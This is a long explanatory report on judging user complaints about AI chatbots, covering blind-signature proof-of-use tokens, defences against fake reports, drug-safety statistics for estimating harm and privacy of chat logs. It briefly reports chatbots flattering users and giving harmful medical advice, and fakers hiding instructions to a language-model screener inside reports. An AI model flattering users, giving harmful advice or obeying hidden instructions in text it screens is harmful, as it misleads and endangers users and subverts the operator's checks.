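A report on an AI system could come with evidence that the reporter has really used it. The vendor and the company that processes payments both have such evidence. A customer could prove her use by logging in through her account, but then the vendor could learn who had complained. Blind signatures, which the cryptographer David Chaum invented, avoid this problem. Each user gets one blindly signed token a month as proof of use.

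1. The user's app makes up a long random number, the token, and keeps it secret.
2. The app disguises the token by combining it with a second random number, and sends the result to the issuer, which may be the vendor or the payment company. This disguising step is called blinding.
3. The issuer checks that the account is real and has not already had this month's token. It signs the disguised number without learning the token.
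4. The app removes the disguise, which leaves the original token with a valid signature.
5. When the user wants to report something, she sends the token and signature to the operator along with her report, without logging in to her account.
6. The operator checks the signature against the issuer's public key and looks for the token in a list of tokens already spent. If it is not there, the operator accepts the report and adds the token to the list.

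*Street Rep*, by Hauser, Nilizadeh and colleagues, uses this kind of blinding to let people combine their reputations from several websites without revealing which accounts are theirs. Each calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a public number *n*. The issuer publishes *e* and keeps *d* secret, two numbers chosen so that raising something to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives back the original. To hide a token *c*, the app picks a random *r* and sends *b* = *c* × *r*^*e*. The issuer returns *b*^*d*, which equals *c*^*d* × *r*. The app divides by *r* to get *c*^*d*, the signature on *c*.

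In a small example, *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7. The app picks the token 5 and the random number 2. It computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7 after division by 33, and sends 7 to the issuer. The issuer computes 7⁷, which leaves 28, and returns 28. The app then divides by 2, which in this arithmetic means multiplying by 17, because 2 × 17 = 34 leaves 1. It gets 28 × 17 = 476, which leaves 14, the signature. The operator checks the signature by computing 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5, the token.

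The issuer saw only the 7, and the operator sees only 5 and 14. Even if they share their records, they cannot connect the two, because the 7 could also have hidden the token 13 with the random number 4. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. They also sign a scrambled version of the token, because otherwise a forger could choose a signature and work out a token to match it.

The mathematics doesn't stop the issuer from identifying a user in other ways. If only three people collected tokens that week, or if she collects hers at 9:00 and reports at 9:01, the issuer can guess who she is. It may also recognise the conversation she describes.

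Anonymous credentials extend the idea by letting the holder of one signed statement prove parts of it as often as she likes, such as that she subscribed in November, without anyone being able to link the proofs. *PRSONA* (Gurtler and Goldberg, 2022), in its comparison of private reputation systems, describes another design in which a reviewer shows only that she belongs to a known group of customers. For a chatbot, somebody would have to compile the list of customers, and many of them would object to being on it.

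#### What proof of use does not prove

A valid token shows that somebody with an account obtained it, but not that the chatbot ever mentioned a sore calf or that its advice was wrong. Requiring proof of purchase would not have excluded any of the Amazon sellers' recruits, because they really did buy the products they praised.

On a free chatbot, even proof of use is weak evidence that a report is genuine, because a program can open accounts and hold conversations all day. If tokens are tied to a $20 monthly subscription, a thousand fake reports cost $20,000 instead of almost nothing. But this excludes people on free plans, who may be most of the users, and people who never had an account, such as the Australian patient whose doctor's AI scribe falsely recorded a drug habit, or the partner of someone a chatbot called a "chosen one".

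#### When the vendor issues the tokens

Hauser and colleagues assume that the websites in their scheme follow the rules, because a website has no particular interest in changing its users' scores. Gurtler and Goldberg note that one earlier system based on blind signatures required a lot of trust in the issuer. An AI vendor that issues tokens for rating its own product, however, has an interest in who gets them.

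Suppose an operator would have received 156 reports, 60 of them complaints. If the vendor refuses tokens to 30 of the people who would have complained, because they had already pressed thumbs-down, complaints fall from 38% of the reports to 24%. If it also gives 200 tokens to its own staff to praise the system, complaints fall to 9%, even though every report carries a valid signature.

Several rules would make it harder for a vendor to withhold reporting tokens from unhappy customers or identify who reported. The vendor could issue tokens to every account on the same day each month, before it knows who will be unhappy. It could publish how many it issued, so that an auditor could compare that with the number of subscribers. It should also publish a single signing key, since a vendor that secretly used a different key for each customer could tell from the signature who had reported. Having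 a payment company or an app store issue the tokens instead would remove most of the conflict of interest, because those companies know who paid but have less reason to care what customers think of the answers.

### Checking the conversation itself

Proof that someone used a chatbot doesn't show what it said. Screenshots are easy to forge, but if the vendor digitally signed every conversation, anyone could detect a changed word. The vendor could also look up a conversation by its identification number, if the reporter agrees and the operator trusts the vendor's reply.

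Users can sometimes prove a report is genuine without the vendor's cooperation. Hauser and colleagues describe DECO, a protocol that lets someone prove that data came from a particular website, and prove a statement about that data, while keeping the rest secret. A woman could show that a chatbot had told her to rest without revealing her other messages. But the party checking the proof has to take part in the connection while it is open, so she would have had to set this up on Saturday night, before she had any reason to complain.

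A genuine transcript can still mislead. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer one time in fifty, a rival who asks the same question 149 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one, and can publish it with a valid signature. Hauser and colleagues point out the same weakness in using DECO for reputation, since people could choose to prove only their good scores. In their system, users must commit in advance to the accounts that will count. An operator can similarly limit selective reporting by inviting people at random and asking about their most recent conversation instead of their worst.

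The operator could also put the reported question to the chatbot again. This exposes some invented reports, and repeating the question can give an estimated error rate. But if the chatbot answers a question badly one time in fifty, there is an 82% chance that ten repetitions will all produce good answers, so failing to reproduce a fault is only weak evidence that the reporter lied. The vendor may also have fixed the fault, or the answer may have depended on what the chatbot remembered about the reporter. To test for an effect of memory, the operator would need the reporter's earlier conversations as well, which many people would refuse to hand over.

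### Judging the reporter

An operator can also give more weight to people whose earlier reports turned out to be right. This is unfair to newcomers, and most people who get a dangerous answer from a chatbot have never reported one before. It also requires the operator to link each person's reports, which unlinkable tokens are designed to prevent. Gurtler and Goldberg's own system gives people a new pseudonym at regular intervals and carries their reputation over to it, but they designed it for small communities whose members know one another.

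Another approach limits how much influence can reach a group of strangers. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies it to payments between AI agents. Suppose two honest people each trust Bob up to a value of 10, and Bob invents 10,000 friends who trust one another without limit. Trust can reach the invented friends only through Bob, so together they can draw on no more than 20. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the potential loss stayed within this kind of limit. An earlier system called SumUp applied the same principle to votes, and it would work for reports too. But reports from people without connections would count for nothing, and the operator would need a map of who trusts whom.

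Limits on the number of reports per person are simpler. One reviewer on Base had rated a single agent 1,181 times, and a limit of one rating a month would have stopped that. As Prost observes, such limits work only if identities take some money or effort to obtain, so they must be combined with something like the monthly token.

Holding reports back before publication gives the operator time to notice a burst, like the 6,295 ratings that the linked group on BNB Smart Chain posted in one day, but it also delays warnings to users. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o four days after the rollout started, so a public rating with a two-week delay would have come too late to warn users.

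#### Cairn under simulated attack

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in Cairn, a service where AI agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they use. Cairn starts every entry with one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad one. It then computes the share of good reports, *μ*, and a confidence, *c* = *n*/(*n* + 3), where *n* is the number of real reports. The published score is *c* × *μ* + (1 − *c*) × ½, so an unrated entry scores 0.5.

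One damning report gives *μ* = 1/3 and *c* = 1/4, which lowers the score only to 0.46. Ten damning reports lower it to 0.18. Someone filing fake reports has to keep filing them to hold the score down, because reports lose half their weight every three days. After three days with no new reports, those ten count as five and the score rises to 0.28.

Chard and colleagues tested the scoring with simulated agents that chose one another, received right or wrong answers and then rated the result. Some agents gave wrong answers, some praised only their friends, and some rated every other agent zero. Others behaved well for a while before turning bad, and Cairn detected 95% of these within the simulated period.

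In Cairn, slanderers caused almost no false accusations until they were nearly as numerous as honest raters, and then the system failed abruptly. It detected colluding groups only while they were a minority. Flagged reviewers wrote more than 90% of the ERC-8004 ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, so this kind of scoring would not have worked there, and it has to come after some check on identity.

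Cairn also did badly when agents relied too heavily on its scores. Chard and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score, which is near 1 only if a system catches most offenders and accuses few innocents. At detecting agents that always gave wrong answers, Cairn scored 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured higher-rated partners. It scored only 0.07 when they refused to deal with any agent rated below a threshold, because nobody used the low-rated agents, so nobody reported on them. If a poor rating drove most users away from a chatbot, its operator would need to recruit people or commission tests to keep the rating up to date.

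Discounting old reports also has a drawback when the reports come from people. A chatbot that received one medical report a day would never have more than about five reports' worth of evidence under Cairn's three-day rule. An operator that relies on people would need to count reports for much longer, so each fake would also count for longer.

Cairn uses a small language model to write many of its ratings, and an operator with thousands of free-text reports might want to use one to screen them. Fakers could hide instructions to the model in their reports. When Chard and colleagues had a model judge nearly 15,000 comments from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, it flagged 18 such attempts. A second model mostly agreed with the first one's scores, but agreement was lowest on comments of middling quality, where a screener would need the most help.

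### What each check costs

| Check | What it stops | What gets past it | Cost in privacy | Honest reports it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that hides suspicious reports | Crude or copied fakes | Varied, machine-written fakes | Low | Genuine reports that look odd, often from newcomers |
| Proof of use | People who never had an account | Paid users, and a vendor's own staff if it issues the tokens | Low if the token is blinded | Relatives, patients and perhaps free users |
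| Signed transcript | Invented or altered conversations | One bad answer picked from many tries | High, unless the reporter can hide most of it | People with embarrassing or dangerous conversations |
| Asking the question again | Faults that never happen | Fakes about faults that are too rare to rule out | Medium, or high if the answer depended on earlier chats | True reports of rare or repaired faults |
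| Weight by past record or trusted contacts | New fake accounts | Fakers who behave well at first | Medium, because the operator must follow people over time | First-time reporters |
| Limit per person | Floods from one account | Many accounts | Low with tokens | A few from people with several bad experiences |
| Delay | Sudden bursts | Slow campaigns | Low | None, but warnings arrive late |

Prost's simulations show a similar trade-off. He ranks scientific authors by the weakest of several signals, so that inflating one gains nothing. Networks of fake identities lost rank, but the ranking of honest authors also became a less accurate guide to their quality. Criticisms were rarely settled because the necessary evidence was seldom available. An operator that requires proof before counting a complaint would probably have the same problem, which would benefit the vendor.

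It is better to accept reports with different amounts of evidence and publish a separate total for each level of evidence. Xiong and colleagues recommend this for ERC-8004 as a first step, with one count for ratings backed by a verified transaction and another for the rest. For chatbots, the operator could ask for transcripts from a random sample of reporters, or only for the most serious claims. If the verified reports are much more favorable to the chatbot than the unverified ones, the operator should find out why before discarding any. The gap could come from fake reports or from people with true complaints who didn't want to show anyone the conversation.

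## Estimating how often things go wrong from incomplete reports

An operator who has weeded out every fake report still does not know how often an AI system fails, because most of the people it failed never wrote in. Suppose two invented chatbots, Assistant A and Assistant B, sometimes give medical advice that harms the person who follows it. Over three months, this happens:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
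|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 400,000 |
| Chance of harm | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Users harmed | 1,000 | 800 |
| Share of harmed users who report | 2% | 1% |
| Reports | 20 | 8 |
| Reports per 100,000 users | 2 | 2 |

B is twice as dangerous as A, but its harmed users report half as often. The operator sees only the 20 reports about A and the 8 about B, so A looks much worse. Dividing each count by the number of users corrects for A's popularity but makes the two look equally dangerous, because B's lower reporting rate exactly cancels its higher rate of harm.

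The number of reports equals the number of users times the chance of harm times the reporting rate. The operator wants to know the chance of harm but sees only the number of reports. The vendor knows the number of users but may not publish it. Nobody has a record of the reporting rate, because harmed users who don't report, whether from embarrassment or lack of time, aren't counted.

Medicine regulators have worked with this kind of evidence for decades. Trials before approval are usually too small to show rare side effects, so regulators also collect spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and manufacturers send in when they suspect a medicine has done harm. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention jointly run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). The FDA kept reports about other drugs in a database called FAERS,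 which it has replaced with AEMS, a new system that also displays the vaccine reports.

### How many cases nobody reports

Researchers measure under-reporting by searching intensively for side effects among a group of patients and then checking how many of the cases had reached the official database. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) covers 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median share of cases missing from the database was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

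An operator might try to correct the chatbot reports with these figures. If 6% of harmed users report, A's 20 reports imply 333 harmed users, a third of the true number. With reporting rates of 18% and 2%, the ends of that middle range, the estimates for A are 111 and 1,000. The same rates give 44 and 400 for B, both below the true number of 800. A and B still look equally safe whatever single rate the operator picks, because the correction multiplies both counts by the same amount.

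Serious harm doesn't reliably bring more reports either. Hazell and Shakir found that general practitioners failed to report 80% of serious reactions, compared with 95% of all reactions, but in hospitals the figure for serious reactions was still 95%. Reporting rates also vary from place to place. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, a drug reaction in which sheets of skin die and peel away, is hard for a doctor to overlook. Yet according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, Canada's monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes over six years, while an Australian centre reported 71.6% of its 81 patients with severe skin reactions. One hospital with an interest in the subject may be more diligent than a whole country, so a rate measured in one place may not apply in another.

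It is better to measure the reporting rate for the product in question. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022) did this in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* for a glaucoma medicine and a brand of artificial tears made by their employer. They compared spontaneous reports per daily dose sold with reactions per daily dose in a study that actively followed patients. An operator could do the same for a chatbot by surveying its users.

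### When publicity brings in reports

Reporting rates also change over time, often because of the news. In France, reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, more than doubled after the problem received attention in 2001, according to *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles*. That year, the manufacturer of cerivastatin, a cholesterol medicine, withdrew it because of this side effect. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) describes a "ripple effect", in which reports also rose for related medicines still on sale.

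Suppose a newspaper runs a story about Assistant A missing a blood clot, and the share of A's harmed users who report rises from 2% to 6%. A's quarterly total rises from 20 reports to 60, even though A is no more dangerous than before. If the story also reminds some of B's users of their own experience and doubles B's reporting rate, B's total rises from 8 to 16.

Telling publicity from a real change is rarely this easy. *Alopecia Risk With GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists* found that reports of hair loss among people taking the weight-loss drugs semaglutide and tirzepatide jumped around the time the FDA flagged the problem in 2023. The study could not rule out that media attention was responsible. The number of patients was also growing quickly, and tirzepatide had only been on the American market since 2022, so reports would have risen somewhat anyway.

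An official notice alone may do little to increase reporting. The European Union keeps a list of medicines that it wants doctors and patients to watch especially closely. In *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?*, Segec, Slattery and colleagues (2020) compared reports in the 12 months before and after 11 medicines joined the list. They found no immediate jump for any of them, only a gradual rise afterwards.

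Paying people to report could also change the reporting rate. In October 2026 the US health department announced that it would reimburse doctors who report suspected vaccine side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). If the payments work, reports will rise even if vaccines are as safe as before, and anyone who compares 2027 with 2025 will have to allow for that. Similarly, if an operator starts paying for chatbot reports or makes the report button more visible, its figures from before and after the change won't be directly comparable, so it should publish the date of the change.

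Cutroneo and colleagues suggest plotting reports over time and comparing the periods before and after the publicity. A chatbot operator can also record when the harm happened as well as when the report arrived, and ask what prompted the person to write. If most of the new reports describe events from before the newspaper story, the story probably prompted people to report old cases. If the events cluster after a software update, the system may have got worse.

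### Comparing complaints with other complaints

Regulators often know neither how many people took a medicine nor what share of them reported. They can avoid needing either number by looking at disproportionality, which means asking whether one kind of complaint makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of other products' reports. Suppose A and B also attract complaints about other things, such as wrong dates and lost conversations:

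| | Harmful medical advice | Other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant B | 8 | 36 |
| Assistant A | 20 | 180 |

The reporting odds ratio divides B's ratio of harm reports to other complaints by A's: (8/36) ÷ (20/180) = 2.0. This is the right answer, and the operator can compute it without knowing the number of users or the reporting rate. It works here because other problems affect the same share of each assistant's users, 0.9%, and users report them as readily as they report harm. B's low reporting rate therefore shrinks both numbers in its row by the same factor and cancels out.

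With so few reports, a ratio of 2.0 could be luck. To find a 95% interval, the operator first calculates the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm, which is the square root of 1/8 + 1/36 + 1/20 + 1/180, or 0.456. The logarithm of 2.0 is 0.693, so the interval on the log scale is 0.693 ± 1.96 × 0.456, which converts back to about 0.8 to 4.9. By the usual convention, as Cutroneo and colleagues describe it, a signal needs at least three reports (some analysts ask for five) and an interval entirely above 1. B has enough reports, but its interval includes 1, so it isn't a signal yet. If the next quarter's counts were the same, the interval for both quarters together would be 1.06 to 3.8, and B would just qualify.

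#### When the ratio misleads

The ratio compares the mix of complaints about A with the mix about B, so it is misleading if their other complaints differ too. In the table below, B's users always report at a rate of 1%, and A has 20 reports of harm and 180 other complaints unless otherwise shown.

| The truth | B's reports of harm | B's other complaints | Reporting odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is twice as harmful and otherwise like A | 8 | 36 | 2.0 |
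| B is exactly as harmful as A and has half as many other faults | 4 | 18 | 2.0 |
| B is twice as harmful and has twice as many other faults | 8 | 72 | 1.0 |
| B is twice as harmful, but publicity has doubled A's reports of harm to 40 | 8 | 36 | 1.0 |

Fixing lost conversations can make a vendor's chatbot look more dangerous, and a chatbot that is bad at everything can look normal. Checking many kinds of complaint adds false alarms. If the operator compared two identical assistants on 40 kinds of complaint, at least one kind would probably cross the threshold by chance.

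Differences between users can also distort the comparison. People with diabetes are more likely than others to get pancreatitis, so a diabetes medicine can collect reports of pancreatitis that the disease caused. Similarly, if B's vendor advertises it to patients, its users will ask more medical questions, and a larger share of its reports will be about bad medical advice, even if its answers are as good as A's. The operator could compare only reports from people who asked about their health. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend starting with all the reports and using such restrictions as a further check, because a narrow comparison can hide a real problem. For example, a cancer drug's heart risk may not show up when the drug is compared only with other cancer drugs that also damage the heart.

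For these reasons, Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using disproportionality to compare the safety of two medicines directly. A fair comparison would need evidence that people report problems with both medicines equally often. They cite a review of 100 published analyses, many of which overstated what such ratios can prove. When regulators find a signal, they read the reports behind it, looking for duplicates, other explanations and a plausible connection with the medicine. An operator who found a signal for B would similarly read the conversations and have physicians check the advice, rather than publish the ratio of 2.0 as a safety score.

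### Watching reports as they arrive

Checking the figures every week can reveal a dangerous update sooner than waiting three months, but repeated checks raise the risk of a false alarm. Someone who checks accumulating data ten times, each time accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, runs a total risk of about 19%. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) designed the test for unfair loan algorithms mentioned earlier to avoid this problem. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, they show how an operator can check after every report and still keep the total risk below a limit chosen in advance.

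The test compares each group's share of a system's users, μ⁰, with its share of the reports, μ. The operator chooses a factor β, and for each group the test weighs two hypotheses:

- the null hypothesis, μ < β × μ⁰, under which the group is not over-represented by as much as β;
- the alternative, μ > β × μ⁰.

For example, if people over 65 make up 10% of a chatbot's users and the operator sets β to 2, the null hypothesis is that they send less than 20% of the reports.

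In the version that performed best overall, the test works like a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis. The gambler starts with one dollar of play money. Each report from someone over 65 multiplies the money by 1.8, and each report from someone younger multiplies it by 0.8. If older people send 20% of the reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average. If they send half of the reports, the money typically grows by 20% with each report. The real test adjusts the size of its bets as reports come in.

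A gambler who cannot gain on average has at most one chance in 290 of ever turning one dollar into 290. So if the operator watches 29 groups and raises an alarm only when a group's money passes $290, the chance of any false alarm is at most 29/290, or 10%, however long the test runs. In the example, passing $290 takes about 32 reports.

#### From reports to harm

An alarm shows only that a group is over-represented among the reports. Its members may suffer more harm, or they may be quicker to complain. To separate the two, Dai and colleagues assume that no group files more than *b* times the average number of reports per case of harm. A group's over-representation, β, equals its relative risk (its rate of harm divided by the average rate) multiplied by its relative rate of reporting each harm. Its relative risk must therefore be at least β/*b*. For example, if β is 1.75 and *b* is 1.25, the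 group's relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4.

The operator cannot check the 1.25 from the reports alone. The assumption also guards only against groups that report too readily, not against groups that report too little. Suppose an operator treated the users of A and B as two groups in one population. B has 28.6% of the users and 8 of the 28 reports, which is also 28.6%, so its over-representation is 1. B's users face 1.56 times the average risk, but when something goes wrong they report it at 0.64 times the average rate. The test would not flag B, however many reports arrived in those proportions.

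#### Vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues ran the test on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They processed the reports in the order they arrived and monitored 29 groups defined by age and sex. Every version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports. The betting method flagged them on March 23, 2021, after 61 reports, when β was 2, and on April 5, after 80 reports, when β was 3. Boys aged 12 to 17 followed in May or early June, around the time the vaccine became available to 12-year-olds. Published studies did not identify young men as the group most at risk until later.

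The researchers ran this test in hindsight, so they already knew to select the reports that mentioned myocarditis. In early 2021, somebody would have had to learn that from doctors' accounts of individual patients. The researchers also had to estimate how many young men had been vaccinated by multiplying the share for that age by the share for men.

For the mortgage test, Dai and colleagues took about 183,000 applicants whom three large American lenders had rejected in 2019, and counted a rejection as harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to income. Nobody had collected actual complaints, so they simulated them under three assumptions about who would complain. The table gives averages for the betting method over 100 random orders of the reports.

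| Who complains | Reports before the first alarm, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of the flagged group | Reports before the first alarm, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of the flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants in good financial health | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Every rejected applicant | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants in poor financial health | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

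The groups the test flagged had been treated worse, even when most complaints came from people the lender had good reason to reject. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 made the test up to 26 times slower, so Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and raising it as reports accumulate. A faster version, whose guarantee holds only approximately, was less reliable, and at one setting the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of just 1.05.

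To use the test, a chatbot operator must know each group's share of users. The groups could also be kinds of use, such as medical or legal questions, and the operator would then need to know each one's share of conversations.

### Asking a random sample

An operator can avoid most of these assumptions by choosing users at random and asking each of them whether the advice harmed them. Among 10,000 users of each assistant, it should expect about 10 harmed users of A and 20 of B. If the survey found those numbers, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from 0.9 to 4.3, so the two could still be equally safe. With 20,000 users each, the expected counts are 20 and 40, and the interval would run from 1.2 to 3.4, which would indicate that B is worse. Because the actual counts vary by chance, a survey of 10,000 users each would find a statistically significant difference only about 45% of the time,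 and one of 20,000 each about 73% of the time.

The operator can also use the survey to estimate reporting rates. A harm rate of 10 in 10,000 among a million users means about 1,000 people were harmed, so the 20 people who used A's open form were about 2% of them. For B, 8 of about 800 harmed people reported, or 1%. Until the next survey, the operator can use these rates to interpret the open form's weekly totals, as long as people haven't become more or less likely to report.

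The survey result can be biased if harmed users are more likely to answer than unharmed ones. Suppose the operator invites 40,000 users of A, 40 of whom were harmed. If half of the harmed users answer, because they have something to report, but only a quarter of the unharmed do, the operator receives 20 reports of harm among about 10,000 answers. The estimated rate for A is then about 20 in 10,000, which is double its true rate and equal to the true rate for B. The operator can narrow the gap in response rates by offering everyone a small payment and sending reminders. It can also telephone some of the people who did not answer to see whether their experiences differ.

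Random samples rarely catch very rare harm, so using them to compare how often two assistants cause it would be impractical. If the rates were 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 50,000, the same precision would require sampling two million people for each assistant, which is more users than either has. The operator would still need the open form for such cases, and experts for harm that users never noticed.

#### What the FDA's Sentinel system adds

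The FDA's Sentinel system monitors medicines using the records that insurers and health systems already keep of prescriptions and diagnoses, so it doesn't depend on reports or surveys. The FDA sends out a question, such as how many people had a stroke within a month of starting a certain medicine. Each organisation runs it on its own records and returns only totals, so the patients' files stay where they are. Because the records include people who fell ill but never suspected the medicine, as well as people who took it without trouble, the FDA can count both the cases and how many people took the medicine.

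Cutroneo and colleagues say that spontaneous reports are good for detecting rare reactions typically caused by medicines, while health records are better for events that are common anyway, such as heart disease and cancer. When a chatbot invents a court case, the source is clear, so one report is informative. Depression is common among people who have never used a chatbot, so even a thousand reports from depressed users would be weak evidence that chatbots cause it. To find out whether they do, an operator would have to compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots, or heavy users with light ones.

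Nothing like Sentinel exists for AI systems, because no single record contains both the advice and what happened afterwards. The vendor of the chatbot that told the woman with the sore calf to rest has no record of her blood clot, and her insurer, which does, has no record of the chatbot. Until someone can link such records with patients' consent, the nearest substitute is a survey that asks patients about both the advice and the outcome.

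### Epidemic phases for AI incidents

During an epidemic, health agencies have to act on incomplete counts, so they often describe the situation in phases, such as acceleration or decline. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, apply this idea to AI incidents. They propose six phases:

1. no evidenced occurrence;
2. rare occurrence;
3. rapid expansion, unmitigated;
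4. endemic (steady and persistent), unmitigated;
5. endemic, mitigated;
6. rare, mitigated.

Each phase is matched to a different response, from watching for early signs to mandatory reporting and audits. Abraham and colleagues identify the phase using the AI Incident Database. They estimate how many recent incidents have yet to appear in it, divide the incident count by a measure of use, and adjust for how much attention the subject was getting on Google. They then use statistical methods to look for points where the pattern changed.

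They checked the method on self-driving cars, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision and disclose the miles driven. Since 2019, the monthly number of incidents in the AI Incident Database has barely followed the number of official collision reports. The correlation was 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and allowing for delays of up to six months did not raise it above 0.20. The two sources put a month in the same phase 15% of the time, compared with 10% expected by chance. In more than half of the months, the database contained no incidents even though companies had reported at least one collision.

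Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts, not a formula, should assign the phase, using the data as one input. To show how, they read the database's accounts, excluding Tesla's cars because a human supervises them, and identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, Cruise's deployment in 2022 and Cruise's exit in 2023. Two of these dates matched important changes in the official figures. That is encouraging but not a strong test, because they had already analysed those figures. A panel that had never seen them would provide better evidence.

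They also studied deepfakes. No official count exists, so they measured use by the number of people who had bookmarked eight deepfake programs on GitHub. Adjusted for use, risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months, while the raw number of incidents rose sharply only in 2023. The timing held when they varied their settings, but bookmarks are a weak substitute for use, since one person with one program can make thousands of videos. The label for the recent period also depended on judgement. Their six-phase rules classed it as "endemic, mitigated", but they called it "unmitigated" because they knew of no measure that had reduced deepfakes in general.

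For a reputation signal, phases are most useful for describing change over time. They cannot rank A and B, because both might be in the "endemic" phase even if one is twice as dangerous as the other. They also need a denominator, or growth in A's sales could look like a rapid expansion of harm.

### What to print beside a score

A score without its background invites the mistakes made with the 20 and the 8. If the larger survey turned out exactly as expected, the operator could print this:

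| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 4.1, phone app and website | 2.0, phone app and website |
| Period of use | September 1 to November 30, 2026 | September 1 to November 30, 2026 |
| Users, according to the vendor | 1,000,000 | 400,000 |
| Users asked at random | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Users who answered | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Users harmed by medical advice, per 10,000 | 10 (likely range 6 to 15) | 20 (likely range 14 to 27) |
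| B's rate compared with A's | | 2.0 times (likely range 1.2 to 3.4) |
| Unprompted reports (not for comparison) | 20 | 8 |

The table has a row comparing the two assistants because readers tend to compare ranges by eye. The ratio's range excludes 1, which is evidence of a difference even though the ranges for A and B overlap slightly, at 14 and 15. When the ratio's range includes 1, as it probably would with 10,000 answers each, the operator should list the assistants as tied instead of ranking them.

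A new version will have few answers at first. If the 20,000 answers about A covered four versions equally, each version would have 5,000 answers and about five harmed users, with a likely range of 3 to 23 per 10,000. The operator can make a new version's estimate less noisy by combining it with data from earlier versions. Suppose the newest version has 9 cases in 5,000 answers, or 18 per 10,000, while earlier versions averaged 10 per 10,000. Treating the earlier average as another 5,000 answers with 5 cases gives (9 + 5)/10,000, or 14 per 10,000. But this also weakens early evidence of a bad update, so the operator should publish both figures and label the combined one.

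An estimate of zero needs a range too. If 300 people have answered questions about a new version and none was harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1 in 100, ten times A's rate. Dividing 3 by the number of people who answered gives this rough upper limit.

Recent figures also understate harm, because some reports arrive late. In the data on self-driving cars, the average delay between an incident and its report was 170 days. If half of the reports about harm in a given month usually arrive by the end of that month, and the operator has 20 for November when the month ends, its best estimate of the eventual total is 40. It can publish both numbers and mark November as incomplete.

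Some of this will be lost when others repeat the score. In early 2026, the AI Incident Database wrote on its blog that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model". Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later a Guardian headline presented the post as a study. Operators cannot stop journalists from shortening a table, but they can give them a sentence to copy that includes the range, such as "Between 14 and 27 of every 10,000 users of Assistant B said its medical advice had harmed them."

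## Keeping conversations private while publishing totals

Nobody can identify the woman with the blood clot from a figure such as "14 to 27 of every 10,000 users". But to produce that figure, the operator has to collect reports like hers. Her report includes the evening she asked, the long flight, the calf pain and the doctor's visit the next day. Even if it left out her name, a colleague who knew she had just flown home and seen a doctor that Sunday would recognise her.

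### What can happen to a stored conversation

Many people tell a chatbot who they are without noticing. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied the complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also answered questions about themselves. About a third of the 1.24 million messages contained personal information. The researchers removed the messages they had flagged as stating someone's age, gender or country, then asked a language model to infer those facts from the rest. On a scale where 1 means every guess was right, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The first 5% of a history contained most of the clues to country and gender.

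Country and gender don't identify a user on their own, but they narrow the search, and the same conversation history may mention an employer or a rare illness. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), a study of how people's requests develop during a conversation, argues that unusual language can identify a writer even after redaction. It recommends limiting who can see the logs and keeping less log data.

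Small totals can also expose people. If an operator publishes that one of a hospital's two psychiatrists complained about the AI scribe, the other will know who it was. Leaving out the small number may not help. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Even though the table omits the "high" category, readers can work out that it contains one conversation.

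Courts and hackers can also obtain stored text. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case. The same year, hackers exposed about 13,000 selfies and identity documents from Tea, an app on which women anonymously reviewed men they had dated. Users had submitted them to prove who they were. An operator that demands proof from people who submit reports creates a similar collection.

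#### The sale of Character.AI's chat histories

Character.AI runs chatbots that play characters, and many users have treated them as friends, therapists or lovers. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its business up for auction. Oregon's justice department said that chats from more than 21 million American accounts were for sale, including over 2.1 million accounts registered to minors (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*). It warned that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data.

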